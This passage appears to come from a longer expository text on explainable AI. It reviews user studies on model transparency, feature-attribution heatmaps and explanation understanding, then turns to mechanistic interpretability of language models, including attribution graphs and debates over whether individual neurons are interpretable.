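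Two imaginary participants illustrate the researchers' explanation. Anna sees the formula, does the sum and correctly guesses that the model will predict about $1.5 million. Her guess stays on the screen while she decides what the apartment is worth. Ben sees only the box, so he can't do the sum. He finds the apartment odd, assumes that the model allows for this and guesses a lower figure. The model's $1.5 million then surprises him, and his own lower guess stays on his screen while he values the apartment.

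Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the way a visible number pulls people's estimates toward it. Anna's anchor is too high because she can simulate the model so well. Information overload is the other part of the explanation, since Anna is less likely to notice that the apartment is strange when the display shows more figures.

Anna can see from the coefficient how much the model adds for a bathroom, but not why, or for which apartments the figure stops making sense. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same limitation.

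The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but the estimates of people who saw the coefficients were further from the actual price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

### Results on ordinary apartments

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at simulating the model, as the researchers had predicted. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even worse than those who saw a closed box. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000.

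Seeing a model's formula can make someone worse at predicting its output. People with the closed box had watched the model price ten apartments and could guess by comparison. People shown the eight coefficients had a long sum to work out, and one term looked wrong because the coefficient for total rooms was negative. It compensated for the overlap between that feature and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The eight-feature model was completely transparent, and a patient person with a calculator could have reproduced every prediction. This made it simulatable in Lipton's terms, but these participants could not simulate it well in practice.

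Better simulation did not lead people to follow the model more closely. The planned comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one showed no significant difference. People who saw the short formula reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on that confidence. The group with eight visible coefficients followed the model least.

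The final estimates for ordinary apartments hardly depended on how the model was presented. The largest difference in average error between the four groups was about $16,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the average price. Participants were much more accurate with a model than without one, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same. The model now priced the three-bathroom apartment at $150,000, and the group that saw two coefficients gave an average of $146,000.

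### Estimating first, and flagging the odd apartments

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's help and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not.

The purpose of this design was to calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves towards a piece of advice:

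weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The planned comparison again showed no significant difference. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also pool the groups in an appendix table, where visible coefficients made a significant difference to the weight of advice. The averages were 0.64 for both groups that saw coefficients and 0.55 for people with the hidden two-feature model. In the first experiment, the pooled results for following the model went in the opposite direction. The finding that visibility does not make people follow a model therefore holds for the planned comparison but is less certain in general.

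In a small trial run for this experiment, people saw the model after each apartment instead of at the end. Those with the two-feature formula soon began to give first estimates close to the model's predictions, before seeing them. They had apparently learned the formula and were using it. That should help with ordinary apartments, but it would also lead them to repeat the bathroom error in their own estimates.

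The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the model's output, so they had no guess of their own to anchor on. The experiment also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. When they reached either invented apartment, half of the participants saw a message in red about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account.

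Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't, for both apartments. With the message, both groups corrected it more. The difference between them disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment, and the remaining difference for the smaller one was not significant.

### How well information overload explains the results

The fourth experiment is the best evidence for overload, because the harm from visible coefficients persisted when there was no guess to anchor on and disappeared when a message directed attention to the odd feature. Overload would also explain why the group with eight visible coefficients did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices.

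Anchoring explains the results for the three-bathroom apartment better than the amount of detail does. If detail were the main problem, people shown eight coefficients should have corrected the model's error least. But in both of the first two experiments, people shown two coefficients had the average estimate closest to the model's price. Anchoring would account for this because they were the ones who could work out the model's price in advance.

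"Overload" is also a strong word for the fourth experiment's display of two coefficients and one fixed adjustment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they mean visual overload, which affects what people notice on a screen, rather than load on working memory. "Distraction" might be a better name, because someone busy following a sum pays less attention to the apartment.

The red message doesn't show whether participants had overlooked the bathrooms, because it both drew attention to them and told people to act on what they saw. A participant who had noticed the three bathrooms but deferred to the formula because its arithmetic looked authoritative would also have lowered her estimate after reading the message. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by tracking people's eyes, or by taking the screen away and asking how many bathrooms the apartment had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues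 acknowledge that they did not measure what participants were thinking as they worked.

The harm is fairly well established for this task, since it appeared in three experiments with different participants. Overload is probably part of the reason, but anchoring and deference may matter as much.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

The price experiments varied complexity only by adding features. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity in sets of if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed.

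The researchers varied the length of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts in it and how often terms recurred. Over the range tested, new concepts slowed people down by around 20 seconds and greater length by about 10 seconds. Repeated terms made little difference. Each additional concept added roughly six seconds, and each additional line about one.

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a recurring condition was written out in full wherever it applied than when it was given a name. The researchers had expected the name to help, since it makes the rules shorter. Perhaps people lost time looking up its definition. The study was also a hard test of whether names help, because the names were unfamiliar and the world was invented. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable helper concepts sometimes sped people up.

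None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, whereas in the price experiments, people who saw eight coefficients simulated the model badly. The participants may explain the difference. Lage and colleagues told theirs to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 they recruited. People who are willing and able to take their time can handle complexity by working more slowly. Others will probably make more errors, as Lage and colleagues expect people to do under a time limit.

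Unlike the three-bathroom apartment task, their tasks also had answers that followed from the rules, so nobody had to notice that a rule was bad.

### Later experiments

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether the results about simple models generalise. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers bar charts of the features that mattered most to two models of Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. The charts had between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. This suggests that how easily people can simulate a model is a poor guide to whether they can judge its quality. It doesn't contradict the finding that short formulas are easier to simulate, because the task was different.

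A closer comparison comes from Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some saw graphs, one per feature, that showed how the model arrived at its predictions. The average error was 109 bikes for people who saw the graphs and 116 for those who did not. This difference was not statistically significant, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. The graphs also made no significant difference to how many people chose to rely on the model (64 per cent with them, 60 per cent without). Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes significantly raised that share, from 51 to 74 per cent.

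This agrees with the results for ordinary apartments, where showing the model's workings changed little. It is weak evidence about the harm, since the study did not single out cases where the model was badly wrong. People also saw the graphs only once, before they started predicting, so the graphs could not distract them while they judged each case.

Other recent work bears on the proposed causes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, describes a user study in which people who received more relevant information spent longer on the task but did no better. The study's researchers attributed this to overload. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people spent much less time on an AI system's suggestion and its explanation when the suggestion confirmed their initial choice. People like Anna, who saw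 the model produce the number they expected, may have done something similar. The same study supports asking for an estimate first, because this nudges people to form their own view before they see the suggestion. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) offers a theory that explanations sometimes do harm because of cognitive load, but does not test it on the price task.

### Who can use visible coefficients

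All the participants in the price experiments were laypeople working online for a flat payment of $1 to $2.50. They lost nothing if they overpriced an apartment, and they used the model for only one short session. An estate agent who priced apartments every day might already know that a third bathroom in a small apartment is worth very little, and might learn over several weeks where the formula goes wrong. The results may not apply to doctors or loan officers, to other kinds of model, or to decisions with serious consequences.

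Some evidence suggests that experts can use coefficients well once they know that something is wrong. *IDEA* (2026) presents a method that expresses a language model's decisions through factors with editable coefficients. Experts reviewed 100 cases that the system had got wrong and removed or added factors, which corrected 38 of the errors. When they gave equivalent feedback in words to a language model that reasoned step by step, the model corrected 12. These experts did not have to detect the errors, which was the hard part for people pricing the three-bathroom apartment. The count also excludes any correct decisions that the edits may have spoiled.

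Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases automatically, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks to see them. Flagging is the hardest of these to do well, because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual, but a real system would have to detect them.

The researchers do not recommend keeping models secret. They designed the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the coefficients and could easily see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

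## Accurate heatmaps that few people could use

The apartment model's formula was short enough to print on a screen. A neural network that reads X-rays may have millions of parameters, so its developers usually show people a post-hoc explanation instead. One of the most common kinds is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a letter or the moments in a recording. Software turns the scores into colours and lays them over the input as a heatmap.

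A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung still has to work out whether the model responded to a tumour, an old scar or a label that the hospital stamped on the film.

### Scoring a heatmap without asking anyone

Researchers usually judge a heatmap by its faithfulness, which they score by computer in two main ways. One is to damage the input and measure how the model's output changes. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, describes a measure that alters the highest-scoring pixels first. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent probability that a picture shows a dog, and this falls to 50, 30 and then 10 per cent as the software blots out the three brightest patches one by one. The average drop from the original 90 per cent is 60 points. If blotting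 out three random patches lowers the probability by only 10 points on average, the heatmap has highlighted pixels that affect the model's prediction.

The other way to score a heatmap is to compare the region it highlights with a region known to matter, such as a box somebody drew around the dog. This assumes that the model relied on the dog itself. If it recognised dogs by their leads, a faithful heatmap would highlight the lead and get a bad score.

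Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that these two kinds of score can give conflicting results for the same heatmap, and that the first depends on how the researcher alters the input. Developers still use both to show that a new method improves on an old one, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive. These developers assume that a more faithful heatmap will help its readers more.

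Early evidence gave reason to doubt this. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) showed 50 people heatmaps from an image model and asked which of two concepts mattered more to the model. They chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### An experiment with a known right answer

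Baer and colleagues wanted to vary only the heatmaps' faithfulness. Earlier studies had compared heatmaps from different methods, which also differ in how cluttered they look. Most had used photographs, where a person can ignore a bad heatmap and recognise the subject, such as a bird, without it. With a real model, nobody knows for certain what the perfect heatmap would be.

The researchers generated wiggly lines of 200 points and told participants that an AI had sorted them into Class A and Class B, though the experiment used no AI. Each line was a random walk (a path that moves up or down by chance at every step) with a 30-point-wide peak or valley added somewhere along it. Lines with an added peak were Class A, and lines with an added valley were Class B. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so without the heatmap it was hard to tell which one determined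 the class.

The heatmap highlighted where to look, but participants had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered, and which of the two to look for. To make a heatmap less faithful, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. At 70 per cent, it missed 9 of the 30 relevant points and covered 9 irrelevant ones instead. The researchers also added some noise to all the heatmaps, including those with full overlap, to make them look like the output of a real method.

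The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw heatmaps of only one quality. In 20 training trials, they predicted the AI's classification and then saw the answer. In 20 test trials, they still had a heatmap but didn't see the answer. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked them what pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average test accuracy | Named the right pattern |
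|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of almost 15 points. Between 70 and 55 per cent, Baer and colleagues found no significant drop and could rule out a drop of 10 points, which would mean two more mistakes in the 20 test trials. They take this as a sign of a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors in the heatmap no longer reduce accuracy.

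The flat stretch is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks. People shown heatmaps with 70 per cent overlap were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. A heatmap that is 55 per cent right may still be worse than one that is 70 per cent right, and an easier task might show the difference. Either way, a developer who raised the overlap from 55 to 70 per cent would see a solid improvement in faithfulness scores, but these users would have got almost nothing from it.

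Individual scores also varied widely. With perfectly placed heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others scored close to chance. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task.

It is unclear why more than half of the group with perfectly placed heatmaps scored below 16. Some people may not have tried very hard, since participants were paid £3 and typically finished in about 12 minutes. Others seem to have considered only the colours. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap when asked about the AI's pattern, writing, for example, that it focused on the "hot areas". A random walk can also partly mask the added peak, so even someone who knew the rule might not have scored 20.

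The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the displaced heatmaps were useless or misleading. It seems quite possible that they misled participants, because a highlight shifted sideways covers part of a peak and a stretch of unrelated line, which together can look like a slope. A participant who concluded that the AI was following trends would have described the highlighted region accurately but been wrong about the AI's rule.

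### Right predictions with the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who scored at least 16 out of 20 with perfectly placed heatmaps, only 12 named peaks and valleys as the pattern. Nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain these eleven people's scores, because someone guessing would score that high only about once in 170 attempts.

They may have known the rule without being able to put it into words. Sokol and Flach relate the gap between replicating a process and understanding it to the difference between knowing how to do something (procedural knowledge) and knowing that something is so (declarative knowledge). Or the participants may have learned a trick for using the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI. One way to find out would be to show them lines in which the overall trend points to one class and the highlighted peak to the other. Someone who says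 "trend" but answers by the peak is using the right rule but describing it incorrectly.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 85 per cent overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but only 8 of them got 16 or more right. Knowing what to look for doesn't help much if the heatmap points slightly to one side of it. Some of the 17 may also have understood less than their answers suggested, since the coders could count an answer as correct for a passing mention of "peaks".

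This makes forward simulation a less direct measure of understanding than it seems. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout the test, so a high score reflects skill in reading heatmaps as well as knowledge of the rule. The simulated AI was also never wrong. A real model might classify lung scans by the hospital's stamp, and a person who had learned this from faithful heatmaps could predict its output perfectly, but forward simulation does not test whether she would realise that the model was no good.

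Baer and colleagues chose their measure with these limits in mind. They draw on Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that researchers should treat understanding as a set of abilities, of which prediction is only one. Their running example is a program that ranks job applicants, including a woman called April. They describe six groups of abilities:

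- Recognising what an output means, for instance that April is ranked tenth.
- Assessing whether an output is inadequate or unreasonable.
- Predicting what the system will do with a given input.
- Intervening to get a chosen result, as April does if she rewrites her application to move up the ranking.
- Explaining what caused an output, or how the system's parts work together.
- Designing such a system by specifying its parts and how they fit together. Training a neural network doesn't count, because the person who trains it never specifies how it works.

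The later abilities tend to be harder, but people don't have to acquire them in this order. Which one matters depends on the purpose. April has to assess whether her rejection was fair, while a developer who finds that it was unfair has to intervene. On this account, the eleven participants could predict but not explain, and we don't need to decide whether they "really" understood.

Critics object that a person can understand something without being able to show it, perhaps because she can't find the words. This may have happened to some of the eleven. A person can also show an ability without understanding, by parroting an explanation or guessing well. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting doesn't count as explaining, nor lucky guessing as predicting. This nearly makes their view true by definition, since they could dismiss any awkward case as not a true ability. Their practical advice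 is better. They suggest asking people to rephrase the explanation and to predict a range of altered cases. They also concede that a philosopher with a more demanding idea of understanding can treat abilities as fallible signs of it.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan raises a more radical objection, that researchers should stop trying to define understanding and instead check directly for what society wants, such as fair decisions. This would work for some goals, but not for human oversight, which requires somebody to understand the system well enough to oversee it.

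### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them, but less reliable. In the heatmap experiment, 59 per cent of people with perfectly placed heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent of those whose heatmaps had 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent of those with 55 per cent overlap, although hardly anyone in these groups could do much better than guess. People's ratings of their understanding had a weak to moderate correlation with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly almost none otherwise. Users can't tell which kind of heatmap they have, so they can't tell whether to trust their own sense of understanding.

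Psychologists had similarly found that people think they know how things like bicycles and crossbows work, but rate their understanding lower once they are asked to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were using feature attributions.

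The participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which decides by majority vote. A widely used method called SHAP calculated how much each of an applicant's features moved the estimate up or down from the average risk of 32 per cent. For one applicant, having three or more dependents might lower it by 7 points. Red cells marked features that raised the risk, and blue cells marked features that lowered it. Added to the average, the contributions gave exactly the applicant's estimate, but the same feature could contribute a different amount for another applicant because the features interacted.

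Forty people worked with a moderator present and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the table, after writing an explanation of the model, after taking an eight-question test, and after seeing their results. The online group also rated its understanding before seeing any explanations.

Explanations raised the online group's average rating from 4.33 to 4.75. Participants then got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, they lowered their average rating to 3.64, below the rating they gave before seeing any explanations. The moderated group did slightly better on the test, with an average of 2.85 correct answers, and its rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73 over the session.

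Part of this fall is not very surprising, since most people who learn they failed a test will think less of their understanding. The scale was also fairly lenient. A rating of 4 meant only that a person thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and someone could know that and still get most of the predictions wrong. The better evidence for an illusion comes from the moderated group, where 19 of the 40 people lowered their rating just from writing down how the model worked, before any test was marked. The online group spent less time on their explanations and showed no significant drop at this stage. Taking the test didn't lower either group's confidence.

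Two studies from 2025 suggest that satisfaction surveys can miss the difference between a useful explanation and an empty one. Both used "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give the reader no useful information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their scores, but the final survey showed no significant differences between actionable explanations, placebic explanations and no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance among people learning how to make the most of Social Security.

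### Reading more than the chart contains

People can also read a chart correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. The interviewees saw three explanations one at a time: a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered his score, a counterfactual explanation (the smallest changes that would have raised his score to 50), and curves showing how his score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

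The researchers asked the same four questions about each of the three explanations, knowing that none could answer them all. The interviewees rarely noticed when an explanation couldn't answer a question. One saw that three features had contributed negatively to Alex's score and concluded that Alex should increase them. But if the score rises with the number of past loans up to five and then falls, an applicant's nine loans may well contribute negatively, and a tenth would lower the score further. All nine interviewees also judged how important a feature had been to Alex's score from the steepness or shape of its curve, which shows only how the score would change if the feature changed.

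Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from programming. An abstraction leaks when its users need to know the details it was supposed to hide. A chart of contributions is simple because it leaves out how the software calculated them. People need those details to know which conclusions are safe, and without them they make their own assumptions.

More information did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and treat the others as confirming it. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate chart failed to correct many of the misreadings, because it never explained what was wrong with people's first inference.

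The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and offers a chart that can. In an online study, 316 people saw either the contribution chart or the curves. Some had only the chart with a short note, some had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no alternative, and some had the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

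People who had only the contribution chart got 28.7 per cent of these six questions right, and people who had only the curves got 16.4 per cent. Explaining the limits raised these scores to 49.7 and 34.3 per cent, and the full Navigator raised them to 65.7 and 60.6 per cent. On the four questions that the charts could answer, people did much better even without a chatbot. Those with the contribution chart, for example, got 67.6 per cent right, and the Navigator raised this to 80.4 per cent.

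So the guidance worked, and it carried over to applicants whom people had not discussed with the chatbot. They had not simply learned to tick "cannot tell" every time, or their accuracy on the other four questions would have dropped. But some of the gain may have come from the instructions. Only the chatbot groups read a page telling them to find out what the chart could and could not show, with sample questions about its limits. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The study had no group with the ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that supplying the right chart isn't enough comes from the nine interviews.

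After using the Navigator, participants were much better at recognising what the charts left out, but they did not rate the charts as significantly easier to understand. People who heard only about the contribution chart's limits rated it as less detailed than people who had no chatbot, although both groups saw the same chart. Even with the full Navigator, people still missed more than a third of the questions that the charts could not answer. The questions tested what people knew about a chart, so somebody could answer all six correctly and still have very little idea of how the network scores applicants.

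## Language models with published weights

A heatmap leaves out everything that happens between a network's input and its output. For some language models, anyone can examine these intermediate steps. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Meta, Google and Alibaba let anyone download the parameters, called weights, of some of their models, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret.

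Anyone with the weights can see every parameter, run the model on any sentence and record every intermediate value. They can also change some of these values and check how the output changes. They usually don't get the training data or the instructions a company adds when it turns the model into a chatbot.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, has 8 billion weights. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take about 250 years. Running a model also produces many intermediate values. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of similar size, has 442,368 neurons, the small calculating units that make up many of its layers. Each neuron takes a new value (its activation) for every token, so a text of 100 tokens produces about 44 million activations.

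The *Neuron Persona Library* is an example of what outsiders can do with this access. It records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its neurons was artificially pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. An AI model sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels. Knowing that this neuron can produce a strange answer also doesn't explain what it does the rest of the time.

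### Numbers without labels

A language model's weights are numbers like 0.0137, which training set to whatever values improved the predictions. Nobody decided what any of them should stand for, and they have no labels, so nobody can look up the weight that stores the capital of Texas. There may be no such weight. Size alone would not be much of an obstacle, since a computer can read 8 billion weights in seconds. The bank's decision tree was also large, but every test in it was a plain question, so a program could search it for any pattern the bank cared about.

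A neuron is more promising to study than a single weight because it combines many weights. It calculates an activation *a* from its inputs and adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream, where *w* is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If a neuron were active only on text about Texas, a researcher could label it "Texas".

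*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that fires on French text and another that fires on six unrelated phrases. Researchers call the second kind polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Four neurons, for example, can represent six concepts if each concept gets a different pair. This works as long as the network seldom has to represent two of them at once. But each neuron is then used for three unrelated concepts, so a researcher can't tell from its activation alone which of them is present.

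Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internals compute. They already have all the numbers in the network and want what Creel calls functional transparency, an understanding of the logic those numbers implement.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers could do this because they worked at Anthropic, which owns the model. Outsiders can use the same method on models with published weights if they have enough computing power.

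The model continues with "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training, and the output would be identical in both cases.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million artificial units called features that together imitate what the neurons contribute. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to have a narrower role than a neuron. The researchers read passages in which a feature is active to work out what it stands for, then label it.

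The researchers then ran the Dallas prompt. The substitute never matches the original model exactly, so they filled the gap with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. For the attention layers, which move information from one token to another, they copied the results from the original model and held them fixed.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the later ones. This gives an attribution graph, a diagram with features as nodes and influences as arrows. Software removed the nodes and arrows that contributed little to the output. The researchers grouped the remaining features by hand, combining several into a single box labelled "Texas". One of these features is active on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

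In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas". "Texas" and a group called "say a capital" together lead to "say Austin". A direct arrow also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two steps and a shortcut at the same time.

These findings describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Without "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. Without "say a capital", it continued with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers also took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California", the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

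The Sacramento result is strong evidence for the two steps, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced it. It doesn't show how much the two steps and that link each contributed to the original answer. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the technique fixes the values in the earlier layers, so certain effects there are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

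### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graph doesn't explain attention, which is a large omission. It shows that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model retrieved it. Anthropic researchers have since begun to trace this. The error nodes are another gap. They leave the method open to Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because the substitute only imitates the model. But the researchers do show how large the mismatch is for each prompt, which is rare among post-hoc methods.

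The labels can also mislead, because people are good at finding meaning in a list of examples. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall that neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that common methods for explaining neural networks, even some that intervene in the network, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The Dallas graph does fairly well by this standard, since memorization was a real alternative and the swap to California was evidence that memorization was not the full explanation.

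The method also takes skill. Lindsey and colleagues say the raw graphs are not much use without the interactive software they built, which takes time to learn. When the method works, a trained user can see the main mechanisms for a single prompt within ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture after an hour or two.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Replacing a model's neurons with learned features is useful only if the neurons themselves are unreadable, and several groups questioned in 2026 whether they are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than it takes learned features of one common kind. They traced influences directly from neuron to neuron, without replacing the neurons.

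In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire goes further and rejects a view he had helped to establish. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, but with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret.

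He also audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. By his estimate, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons expanding what they detect during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well have called these inputs unrelated.

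The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Raters could count that as one job or three, depending on how strict they are. The older figure of 1.7 per cent came from a different model and different tools, so the jump to 90 per cent does not measure how much cleaner networks have become.

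Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given only a description, another language model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random passages with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is not very hard for a neuron about Colorado, since few random passages mention the place.

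In a harder test, the judge estimated a neuron's activation token by token. Switching the neuron off made the model's predictions worse, and substituting the judge's estimates recovered 73 per cent of the loss that such a substitution could recover. This result applied only where the neuron was strongly active. Both tests resemble forward simulation, with a language model in place of the person. They show that the descriptions contain information about the neurons, but neither test was tried with people. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

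*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the Llama model fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). The inputs alone look like a random mixture, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

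Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

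### Replies to Cammarata

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals.

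Potts's criticism is somewhat weaker since the follow-up measurements appeared in November. Hilton's figure is harder to assess because it's unclear what it is a percentage of, but it could be compatible with Cammarata's. The bank's large tree was also readable test by test but hard to understand as a whole. If Cammarata is right, language models, though much larger, are more like that tree than researchers had thought.

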